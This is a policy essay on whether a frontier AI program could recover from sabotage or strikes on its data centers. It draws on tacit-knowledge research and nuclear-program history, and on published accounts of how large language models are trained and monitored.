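# Researcher Know-How and the Survival of an AI Program After an Attack

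## What an AI program is made of, and what knowledge stays unwritten

A frontier AI program is a company's or a state's effort to train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. It depends on very large data centers of specialised chips, and on the researchers and engineers who know how to train models on them. Researchers mostly work in offices, often far from these data centers, so a state could lose its main training data centers to sabotage or bombing and still have nearly all of its staff. How fast the program recovered would depend partly on money and the supply of chips, and partly on how much of the necessary knowledge its surviving staff had.

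Strategists took up this question after March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether by quietly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by striking its data centers. This expectation is supposed to deter the bid, much as the prospect of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack, and the three think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. The argument assumes that sabotage would delay the victim for a long time. If surviving staff could rebuild in a few months, a government might accept the damage and continue. The idea was still being discussed in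 August 2026, when CNAS, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on rivalry between the United States and China over human-level AI. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's author, the former national security official Jacob Stokes, includes sabotage and military strikes among the options of a state that has fallen behind, and calls strikes the most dangerous of them.

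### The parts of a program

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have modelled what a country's AI capability depends on. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), their list includes accelerators (chips built for AI work), electricity, water, data sets and a skilled workforce. A single program also has files that matter after an attack: the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model; the code that runs the training; and the records of what the team tried and how it turned out.

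| Part | Copyable? | How a program loses it | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (chips and the data centers that house them) | No | Physical damage; loss of power or cooling | New chips and buildings; rented or requisitioned machines elsewhere |
| Power and cooling | No | Damage on site or to the grid | Repairs, generators, another site |
| Weights | Yes, easily | Destruction of every copy | A backup, or a new training run |
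| Code | Yes, easily | Destruction of every copy | A backup, or rewriting |
| Data | Yes, though large collections are slow to move | Destruction of the cleaned and sorted collection | A backup, or collecting and cleaning again |
| Experiment records | Yes | Destruction of every copy; loss of the people who can interpret them | A backup, or repeating the experiments, which uses compute |
| People | No | Death, emigration, resignation, dispersal | Hiring and long training |

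The physical parts are enormous and hard to replace. According to estimates in Help Net Security, Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. Any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centers cannot run such racks without rebuilding. So a program that has lost its main site cannot move into just any large data center, even if it has the chips.

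The one recent case of military damage to big commercial data centers shows that files can survive damage to the buildings that house them. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fire suppression. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted the company's warning that recovery would be "prolonged". Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported that Amazon shifted computing work to its other regions. But these were general cloud facilities, and Amazon had spare capacity elsewhere. A training run that fills the largest site in a country may have no second site of the same size to move to.

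Surviving machines would also be needed for other work. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that AI agents already manage tasks in emergency response, transport, telecommunications and banking, so losing the data centers that run them could endanger vital national functions. A government with half its compute left would have to decide how much to reserve for training the next model.

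Weights are much easier to preserve. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive, and one copy in a distant safe is enough to preserve it. Engineers save intermediate versions during training, so if an attack interrupts a run, they lose only the work done since the last version they stored somewhere else. But more copies create more opportunities for theft. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading AI data centers for months and that spies could steal the models inside them. A company that guards against spies by keeping very few copies in very few places makes it more likely that an attack will destroy them all.

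### What people know and cannot easily write down

The row for people is the hardest to fill in because it depends on what they know that isn't in the files. The usual terms for this come from the sociology of science. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can store and copy without meeting its source. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it is hard to pass on except from person to person. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that a technology could in a qualified sense be "uninvented" if its practitioners stopped passing on their skill.

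The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* explains that Polanyi had political reasons for caring about it, since he opposed state planning of science and thought a state could never possess knowledge this personal. His best-known phrase is "we can know more than we can tell", which infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist, who keeps his balance without being able to say how and may even hold a wrong theory of it. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but they cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside.

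Polanyi accepted that motion studies, such as filming the cyclist, can identify some of the movements. But he wrote that the learner must still find the knack of putting them together, and that no instruction does this for him. The medical example is probably closer to AI than the bicycle, since much of the work is looking at a training run and judging whether something is wrong with it.

The sociologist Harry Collins added evidence from laboratories to Polanyi's case, which rests on reflection and psychology experiments. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories from which the technique had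 come. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was by then a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Of the twelve links between laboratories that Collins mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period.

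The details the papers left out were often mundane. In a later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only the circuit diagram put it on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Written instructions could also specify more precision than the laser needed. One laboratory could not machine the electrodes to the shape described by its source's equations, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

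This evidence comes from one inexpensive device and a small set of laboratories. Collins allowed that a laboratory working only from documents might still reinvent the laser. Indeed, a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. Some of the information missing from the journals was also withheld deliberately.

Another reason not to apply the result directly to an AI program after an attack is that Collins studied outsiders trying to acquire a skill, while the staff of a bombed program already have it. A more relevant remark in his paper is that anyone who had built the simplest version of the laser before could build another in a few days. Without that experience, the job could take many months of failure. But the laser builders could buy their parts for the price of a used car, whereas the AI program has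 lost its parts in the attack.

### Unwritable, unwritten and secret

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later sorted the knowledge that people pass on through personal contact into five kinds, according to why it had not been written down. Three groups are enough for judging an attack.

Some knowledge cannot be written down, at least for now. Collins includes what people can only show by pointing or by feel, and abilities such as speaking one's own language correctly without knowing how. Philosophers dispute whether science will one day put all of this into words, but nobody will settle that in the months after an attack. Such knowledge survives the loss of any building, but it cannot be backed up and is lost when the people who have it die or scatter.

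His main example shows how well this knowledge can travel when people carry it. Physicists at Moscow State University had claimed for about twenty years to measure a quality factor of 400 million in sapphire crystals, meaning that the crystals rang for an extremely long time once set vibrating. No Western group could come close. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still failed. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week the Glasgow apparatus gave a comparable result. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal, without a Russian present.

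A second kind of knowledge goes unwritten only because nobody has thought to record it. Collins describes experts who do not realise that a habit matters, and others who do not guess what a newcomer needs to be told. Carrigan gives an example from Iran's uranium enrichment program, whose centrifuges kept going out of balance and destroying themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to unbalance a rotor, and that they needed gloves. By then the program had lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan thinks, probably weeks of work. Survivors of an attack could write this sort of thing down if they realised they knew it. Newcomers could learn it by trial and error, but in AI that uses compute, which the program would be short of. Some of it would no longer be useful, because it concerned the quirks of machines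 that no longer exist.

An AI company may record its training recipe (its choices of data, model design, settings and schedule) in full detail but keep it secret in internal files. Academic papers also leave out details, and one of the laser builders told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Like the weights, a written secret survives an attack if one copy is somewhere safe. It can also survive in the memory of the people who wrote it. If the copies and the people are both lost, outsiders can't reconstruct the secret from the published literature, although they could do so for ordinary engineering.

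Knowledge also moves between these groups over time. Dennis describes the early days of PCR, a method for copying DNA, when each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine. Early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, often needed a student of the inventor to get one running, but today a company can order an accelerator for industrial use. A program whose skill has already gone into software and standard equipment is harmed less by losing people and can restore more of itself from a backup. Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal about new nuclear weapons programs, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a program, but does make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

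### What counts as a setback

The measure of an attack is therefore mostly a measure of time. A setback is the extra time that a program needs to reach a given capability because of the attack. If the program would have reached capability *C* at date *t₀* and now reaches it at *t₁*, then

*S(C) = t₁ − t₀*

The length of a setback depends on *C*. Describing a program as "two years behind" leaves that out. Suppose the attack destroys every large training site, but the weights of the current model survive. The setback is close to zero for anything that model can already do, provided that enough chips remain to run it, but it may be very long for capabilities that require the next model, because training that model requires the lost sites.

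Absolute delay also differs from ground lost to a rival. If a program that leads by six months is set back twelve while its rival continues undisturbed, it then trails by six. If both sides lose twelve months, each is a year late and their order is unchanged, though a third country has gained a year on both. The absolute delay matters to someone who fears the capability itself, whoever has it, while the gap matters to someone who fears that the other side will get there first. The gap also depends on how the setback affects the rival, which may slow down if it had been copying the leader or speed up if it hires the leader's staff.

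Because a program can rebuild several of its parts at once, the total delay is closer to the longest single repair than to the sum of them all. Suppose, for illustration, that new data centers take eighteen months and replacing lost staff takes twelve. The program would recover in about eighteen months whether or not its staff survived. If the state could requisition other machines within three months, recovery would take about twelve months, nine more than if the staff had survived. Survivors' knowledge therefore matters most when computing power can be restored quickly. This rule is only approximate, because skilled people can shorten the wait by getting more out of the remaining chips, and people who have no machines to train models on for a year and a half may take other jobs.

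## Three views of what an attack would leave standing

People who disagree about how long a strike would set back a program often also disagree about the role of knowledge. Some hold that knowledge survives any bombing, so a strike can only delay a program. Others reply that a program can lose knowledge, because only a few people know the most important parts and nobody has written them down. A third view is that knowledge can be set aside, because a damaged program would be short of machines but have more than enough experts. Most of this debate has been about nuclear weapons, and writers on AI have adopted only parts of it.

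### Knowledge survives the bombing

Opponents of military action against Iran's nuclear program often make this argument, and Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran's Nuclear Knowledge Can't Be Bombed Away?* collects several examples to dispute them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association accepts that the United States and Israel could damage Iran's facilities, but says that "Iran already has the knowledge to build the bomb". She expects Iran to recover faster than it could have in the past, because it has diversified its program and researched more efficient ways of enriching uranium. On this reasoning, a strike delays a program less the longer the program has been running.

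Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, extends the argument from buildings to people. Writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, Agahi accepts that killing scientists may slow technical work for a time, but argues that they have already taught others and that the scientific system that produced them remains. The article draws its policy advice from the Soviet collapse of 1991, which left thousands of weapons scientists, engineers and technicians in economically fragile states. American officials feared that unemployment would lead some of them to sell their skills abroad, so the United States supported civilian research jobs for them, partly through the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992. Those officials evidently believed that the knowledge had outlived the Soviet state.

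Wildeford and Delaney object to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* on the grounds that a victim can rebuild. One of the seven conditions they list for why nuclear deterrence worked is that a retaliatory strike would very probably succeed, and they doubt that AI sabotage meets it. Cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development, and a state can rebuild its data centers, move training to other sites or spread it across many. An attacker who doubts the result can't make a convincing threat, especially if the attack might start a war. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

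Wildeford and Delaney do not mention researchers, but their objection depends on some of them surviving, because new data centers are of little use to a state with nobody who can train models on them.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation make a different objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote them, halting AI development would cost a state about as much as suffering an attack, since both mean "loss of the program". A state with nothing to gain by halting has no reason to give in to the threat. This objection assumes that the attack destroys the program, and the threat is weaker still if the program can recover. Suppose a state cares only about delay. Halting delays it by *H* years, for as long as the halt lasts, while continuing delays it by *S* years if a rival attacks, which happens with probability *p*. The state will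 continue if

*pS < H*

A government that needs two years to rebuild and expects a halt to last five loses less time by continuing, even if an attack is certain. Governments would also weigh the money, the deaths and the danger of a wider war, all of which make halting more attractive. The shorter the setback, the more Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on those other harms to deter them.

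Hendrycks and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, do not directly answer the point about rebuilding. Their nearest reply is that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, with supply chains so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. If that is right, *S* could be large, because an attacker could stop the victim from replacing its losses. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage under MAIM comes before the rival has succeeded, as in American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. In their view, it only has to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can better verify what their rivals are doing.

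On their account a delay is enough, and it may matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear case. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that fully automated its AI research might leap far ahead of everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so a one-year delay to the US program alone could put China ahead. Showing that strikes only delay a program therefore doesn't settle whether threatening them would work.

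### Knowledge can be lost

Agahi expects tacit knowledge to outlast the buildings. The article links to MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 paper when explaining the idea, but they argued that such knowledge could die out.

In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi again argue that explicit knowledge stored by many people cannot vanish, short of a social catastrophe, but that skill can, because it decays without practice and is lost if no new generation learns it. Nobody can then recover it by copying, since the instructions were never complete. Relearning it may be no easier than learning it the first time, and the new skill may differ from the old one. Archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools, for example, cannot be sure that they use their ancestors' methods. So if bomb design depends on such skill, and all design and production stopped for long enough (MacKenzie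 and Spinardi suggest two generations), later engineers might still have the drawings but would have to reinvent much of the rest. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they write that if the designers die without successors, their knowledge "dies with them".

The thesis depends on the claim that bomb design needs tacit knowledge. The evidence offered for that claim comes from wartime Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the countries that built bombs later.

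By April 1943 a physicist could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan had room for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. Even in physics the team sometimes depended on one person's intuition. Its early work on implosion, in which explosives compress the bomb's core, was too formal and mathematical, and most of the useful intuition reportedly came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion.

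At Los Alamos, knowing the physics was not enough to build a bomb, but what the physicists lacked could have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this possibility, though they think the historical record suggests otherwise.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including computer specialists, deal with tacit knowledge more directly. By then designers had programs of 100,000 to a million lines for predicting how a weapon would behave, but they said that all these programs were approximations and that it took experience to know which parts of the output to trust. One had tried to put a designer's knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee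 thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another's figures add up to about seventy.

The interviewees had a motive for stressing judgement, since they acquired it through nuclear testing and many opposed a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computer specialists claim that their programs were sufficient. The thesis would face a bigger problem if simple weapons needed much less judgement. The interviews can't rule that out, because nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error.

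Of the later programs, Britain's most closely resembles an AI program that has lost its facilities and kept its experts. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, spread widely across its divisions. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but often did not know how to make the parts because none of them had done that job. Britain took five years to test a bomb, longer than the original project had taken. In 1944 British planners had imagined a staff of fewer than 400 for all atomic research, but by the start of 1952 the weapons work alone had more than 1,000. Lack of skill was only one cause. Britain also had fewer resources for making plutonium,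 and other government organizations were slow to release skilled people.

An AI program that kept all its staff and files would be much better off than Britain, which had a few people from another country's program and almost no files. The comparison with Britain would be closer if an attack spared the lead researchers but killed the engineers who kept the machines running. The survivors might then be able to describe the whole training process but unable to carry out parts of it.

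Other countries had documents but no experienced people. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody who had worked on that bomb, and it needed four years to build its own. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He had to justify his first request for seventy people, and he eventually needed many times that number. According to American officials, Pakistan received a proven design from China and still took several years to master one part of it.

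But all these periods include the time spent making nuclear material, so they cannot show how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests by foreign programs also all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the claim that the skill is so hard to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise both points. They conclude that tacit knowledge plays a significant part, but decline to estimate how many months or years it adds.

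MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue that the loss would be limited. Even after a long halt, people would know that a bomb was possible, which would encourage and guide new efforts. They might get relevant skills from elsewhere, such as the nuclear power industry or the makers of armour-piercing charges. And a state that wanted only a crude weapon might not need most of what the large programs had learned.

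A strike on data centers would not come close to uninventing AI. The staff would still be alive, and the pause would probably last a few years at most. MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualifications to their uninvention argument also apply to AI at least as strongly, since the victim would know that frontier models were possible and could look for skilled people at other companies. Their more modest claim, that the need for tacit knowledge slows any attempt to start again, does apply to AI. They add that other states might then detect the attempt before it succeeded.

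The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programs, goes further in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. It disputes the saying that knowledge cannot be destroyed, since history shows that it can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed". Its argument is mostly about secrecy. Because Iran feared leaks, the Institute thinks it likely that only a few people fully understood the latest work and how its parts fitted together. Successors would know less and face greater personal danger. The attackers also hit buildings that probably held sensitive data, so Iran may have lost some records along with the people who could have rewritten them.

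This mechanism doesn't require a long pause, and it could apply even to knowledge that is easy to write down. But it depends on how strictly Iran divided up the work, which outsiders can only estimate. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory so worried about spies that very few employees saw the whole training recipe.

Even without secrecy or deaths, an organization can lose an ability that the rest of the world still has. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, who doubts that disarmed states could still deter each other through their ability to rebuild their weapons, because weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". He grants that Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a weapons complex as a network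 of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling it. If so, an attack that removed a few experts but left the rest of the network intact would leave the state able to train more.

### Know-how is not what a damaged program waits for

Someone can accept that much knowledge is unwritten and still think that it has little effect on how long a setback lasts. The arguments for this view mostly come from people who were discussing other subjects.

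An early version of this view came from the physicist Eugene Wigner, who advised his friend Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos. As Teller remembered it, Wigner thought that the only difficulty was producing the plutonium, and that putting a bomb together afterwards would be easy. The growth of the laboratory shows that it was not easy, but Wigner was right that most of the effort would go into producing plutonium. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, about fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos.

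Chips may play the same role in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja made their remark about supply chains to defend MAIM, but it also implies that survivors' expertise might make little difference, because a program can't recover until its slowest repair is finished. That holds only if a program that had lost its experts could train newcomers without many chips while it waited for replacements.

Know-how may also be too widespread for an attack to remove. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but building the bomb would have been harder, for the reasons the Soviet and Pakistani engineers discovered.

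*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier AI models, and more in allied European countries. Arnold argues that rivals would find so many laboratories hard to watch. The same dispersal would make it hard to deprive a country of its expertise, since a government could recruit from companies the attack had missed. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* likewise points to surviving scientists in hiding and a dispersed academic pipeline in Iran.

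Arnold also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after developing it with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models required. This suggests that the ability to train strong models had spread well beyond a few American companies. But DeepSeek's developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. If good ideas can make up for missing chips, a program short of chips would need its best researchers even more.

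Finally, machines and software may replace the people. MacKenzie and Spinardi call these "black boxes", meaning technologies that a program can buy and use without knowing how to make them. By the 1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those of the American weapons laboratories of the early 1970s. Iraq had plenty of computing power, a large scientific workforce and much of the specialised equipment it wanted, but by 1991 it still had no final, practical design, partly because it lacked people with the right skills. Another problem was that an Israeli air raid ten years earlier had pushed it towards a harder way of getting nuclear material.

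Software that can do AI research would replace much more of an expert's work than Iraq's computers did. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion", and say that most frontier companies are planning for one. If a program automated its research in this way, much of its expertise would be in the weights of its models, and one backup would preserve it. The program would still need compute to run the models, so a strike on data centers would halt the automated research until the state found other machines, even if the human researchers survived.

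A damaged program might steal a model instead of training one. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The program would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and the theft would give it its rival's current abilities but not the skill to improve on them.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that somebody could at least try to establish.

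How well the program survives an attack depends on how much of its knowledge is unwritten. If a competent outsider could train a frontier model from a company's files, a backup protects the program against the loss of its staff as well as its buildings. If the outsider would get stuck, as the designer with the unfinished textbook would predict, how quickly the program recovers depends on the surviving staff.

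The number of people who hold the unwritten part of the know-how matters just as much. A skill shared by thousands of engineers at a dozen companies would survive almost any attack, but a skill that only a small team has could be lost in an attack, or if the team disperses for other reasons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi were thinking of skill that fades over decades. During a two-year pause, AI researchers might forget less than weapons designers would, because they could practise on small models, or they might fall behind faster, because the field would move on without them. Their skill has to last only until new data centers are ready, so whether it lasts long enough depends partly on the supply of chips.

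Writers also disagree about what attacks on scientists have achieved. In the Middle East Forum article, Shay Khatiri cites the 2020 killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as proof that a program can lose knowledge, and argues for removing Iran's scientists by defection or assassination. Agahi cites the same killing as proof of the reverse, because Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring more enrichment. The two claims are compatible, because Iran could have lost some skill in weaponization, the work of turning nuclear material into a bomb, while expanding enrichment, which other people knew how to do.

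The remaining question is whether AI systems can replace the experts, and how much compute they would need. If they could do most of the experts' work on a small fraction of a program's former chips, killing or scattering its researchers would achieve little. If they needed a large data center, an enemy would have to attack the researchers and the data center separately to remove both human and AI expertise, and an enemy who could carry out only one of those attacks would have reason to choose the data center.

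## How much of the skill of training a large model is written down

Outsiders can now read nearly everything that a laboratory is able to write down about training models somewhat behind the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released the training code, data, logs and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents these as everything another team would need to reproduce the work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a book-length account of how it made SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, including the mistakes along the way. Tunstall, one of the people behind the playbook, writes in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter "never make it into the final paper".

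Frontier companies publish much less than open projects do, so the open projects give the best evidence of how much of the work people can write down. But these projects use fewer chips, and some of the hardest problems appear only at larger scale.

### Choosing the data

Pretraining, the longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Hugging Face thinks the choice of text affects the result more than the model's design does. It published the exact proportions of web pages, code and mathematics used to train SmolLM3 at each stage, and most of the data sets are public, so another laboratory could copy the mixture without talking to anyone.

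Finding a good mixture for a different model takes trials, because sensible ideas often fail. Adding scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse, because their narrow academic style is unlike most writing. Other researchers had recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the training text, expecting it to improve reasoning in ordinary language too. When Hugging Face tried this, scores on English tests fell, and the team settled on 10%. It also tested five ratios of its two main English collections in runs of 100 billion tokens. Automatic methods for setting the proportions had done no better than manual trials in its earlier projects.

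Files can hold the results of all these trials, but they help less in deciding what to try next or when to change the mixture during a run. Hugging Face has no universal rule for when to change it. It might add better mathematical text when mathematics scores stop rising while others improve, and it keeps small, high-quality collections for the end. A newcomer could follow the same advice but would probably need more trials to reach a good mixture.

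### Small experiments and extrapolation

No team can test every choice at full size, so engineers make one change at a time in a small run, compare it with an unchanged run, and keep the change only if it helps. Hugging Face recommends starting from a design that already works. Alibaba began its first Qwen models with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the developers of Kimi K2, another Chinese model, started from DeepSeek's V3. Meta and DeepSeek published those designs, which passed on the results of a great many experiments to people they had never met, a better result than Collins's laser builders achieved with journal articles.

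A published design does not show which changes are worth testing. The parts of a model affect each other, and no team has enough chips to try every combination, so a researcher who guesses well saves compute.

Teams also have to predict the results of a large run from those of smaller ones. They use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) in runs of increasing size. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has shown that at least part of this can be done openly and in advance. The team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before starting a run of about 10²³ operations (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Marin reports that the run did slightly better than predicted.

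Predictions are less dependable when a run is much larger than any before it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded discussion among staff who had trained GPT-4.5, a very large model it had launched that year. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, records that the staff began preparing about a year before the run and studied how each new feature behaved as they increased the scale. They still found that different parts of the work scaled in unexpected ways.

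### Running thousands of chips

Chips fail often in a large training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's pretraining run. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta's engineers attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and more than half to the chips themselves. Even so, the run was doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

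Much of the skill of keeping such a run going is now in software that anyone can download. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's account of its next models, names the public code that trained them and tabulates the settings. It also gives the speed of each run. The 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, about 41% of the theoretical maximum. A newcomer whose chips run much more slowly can tell that something is wrong. Hugging Face has also written a manual on splitting a model across many chips. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, the manual draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips.

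Other problems depend on the particular machines, and Hugging Face met several within hours of starting to train SmolLM3. Training speed fell sharply because the shared storage system was nearly full and kept removing parts of the training data. The team copied all 24 terabytes onto each machine and kept a spare machine loaded with the data in case one failed, but the speed still dropped at intervals. They reproduced the drops on a single machine and traced them to the program that feeds data to the chips. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short tests had not shown the fault. The drops stopped when the team switched to the program they had used for their previous model, but the training loss became noisier. They recognised the noise from a bug they had fixed years earlier, in which long documents went through in order without enough shuffling.

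The playbook now describes these faults, and another team could avoid them. But the engineers found the last one quickly because they had seen something like it before. They would also have lost much of the benefit of their storage work if they had moved to another site.

Survivors of an attack would have to train on new hardware, possibly scattered over several sites. OpenAI's staff said that new generations of hardware fail most often early in a run, before engineers understand them, and that failures fall sharply later. For GPT-4.5 they also needed more chips than any one cluster had, so they trained across several. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of annotated extracts from their discussion, quotes their chief system architect as saying that they could not have used the same software as for GPT-4. Experience of starting up an unfamiliar cluster would help survivors more than knowledge of the old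 one.

### Watching the run

Once a run has started, engineers look for signs that it is going wrong. The most familiar sign is a loss spike, a sharp jump in a curve that otherwise falls smoothly. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, in *K2-V2* (2025), described a way of detecting spikes automatically. In essence it calculates

*z = (y − m) / s*

where *y* is the current loss, *m* is the median loss over roughly the last 1% of the run's planned length, and *s* is an estimate of how much the loss normally varies over that stretch. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a newer family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, uses the same score. It counts a spike whenever *z* exceeds 5, and lists the number of spikes for each run and how often the team went back to an earlier saved version.

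Engineers once improvised their responses to spikes and now follow something closer to a rule. *COPUS* (2026) gives some of the history. Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Each time, they returned to a version saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of data that had set off the spike. Meta's staff, whose training logs for the OPT model are public, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) before restarting. Newer systems let narrow spikes recover on their own and automatically return to a saved version only after wide ones.

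Some spikes also have a known cause. Adam, a common method of adjusting the weights, scales each step by a running average of recent squared gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each weight. If engineers suddenly raise both the learning rate and the amount of data per step, the average lags behind, and the loss jumps because the steps are too large until the average catches up. An engineer who knows this can ignore such a spike.

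Other spikes are still hard to interpret, even for experts. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many more of them than its earlier 8-billion-parameter run. The larger run was public, and Marin reports that some people outside the project said it was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. The team carried on because the loss recovered quickly after each spike, but it eventually had to fix the run by adding QK norm, a change to the model's design that keeps some of its internal values from growing too large.

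These people were all looking at the same curve, but they disagreed about a question that nobody could answer with confidence. Hugging Face admits that researchers do not fully understand training instabilities. In *K2-Horizon*, the size of the gradients, an obvious candidate for an early warning, gave little notice of a spike. Some of what is missing from the documents is therefore knowledge that nobody has. An attack on the staff couldn't destroy that knowledge, and the survivors would have to discover it like anyone else.

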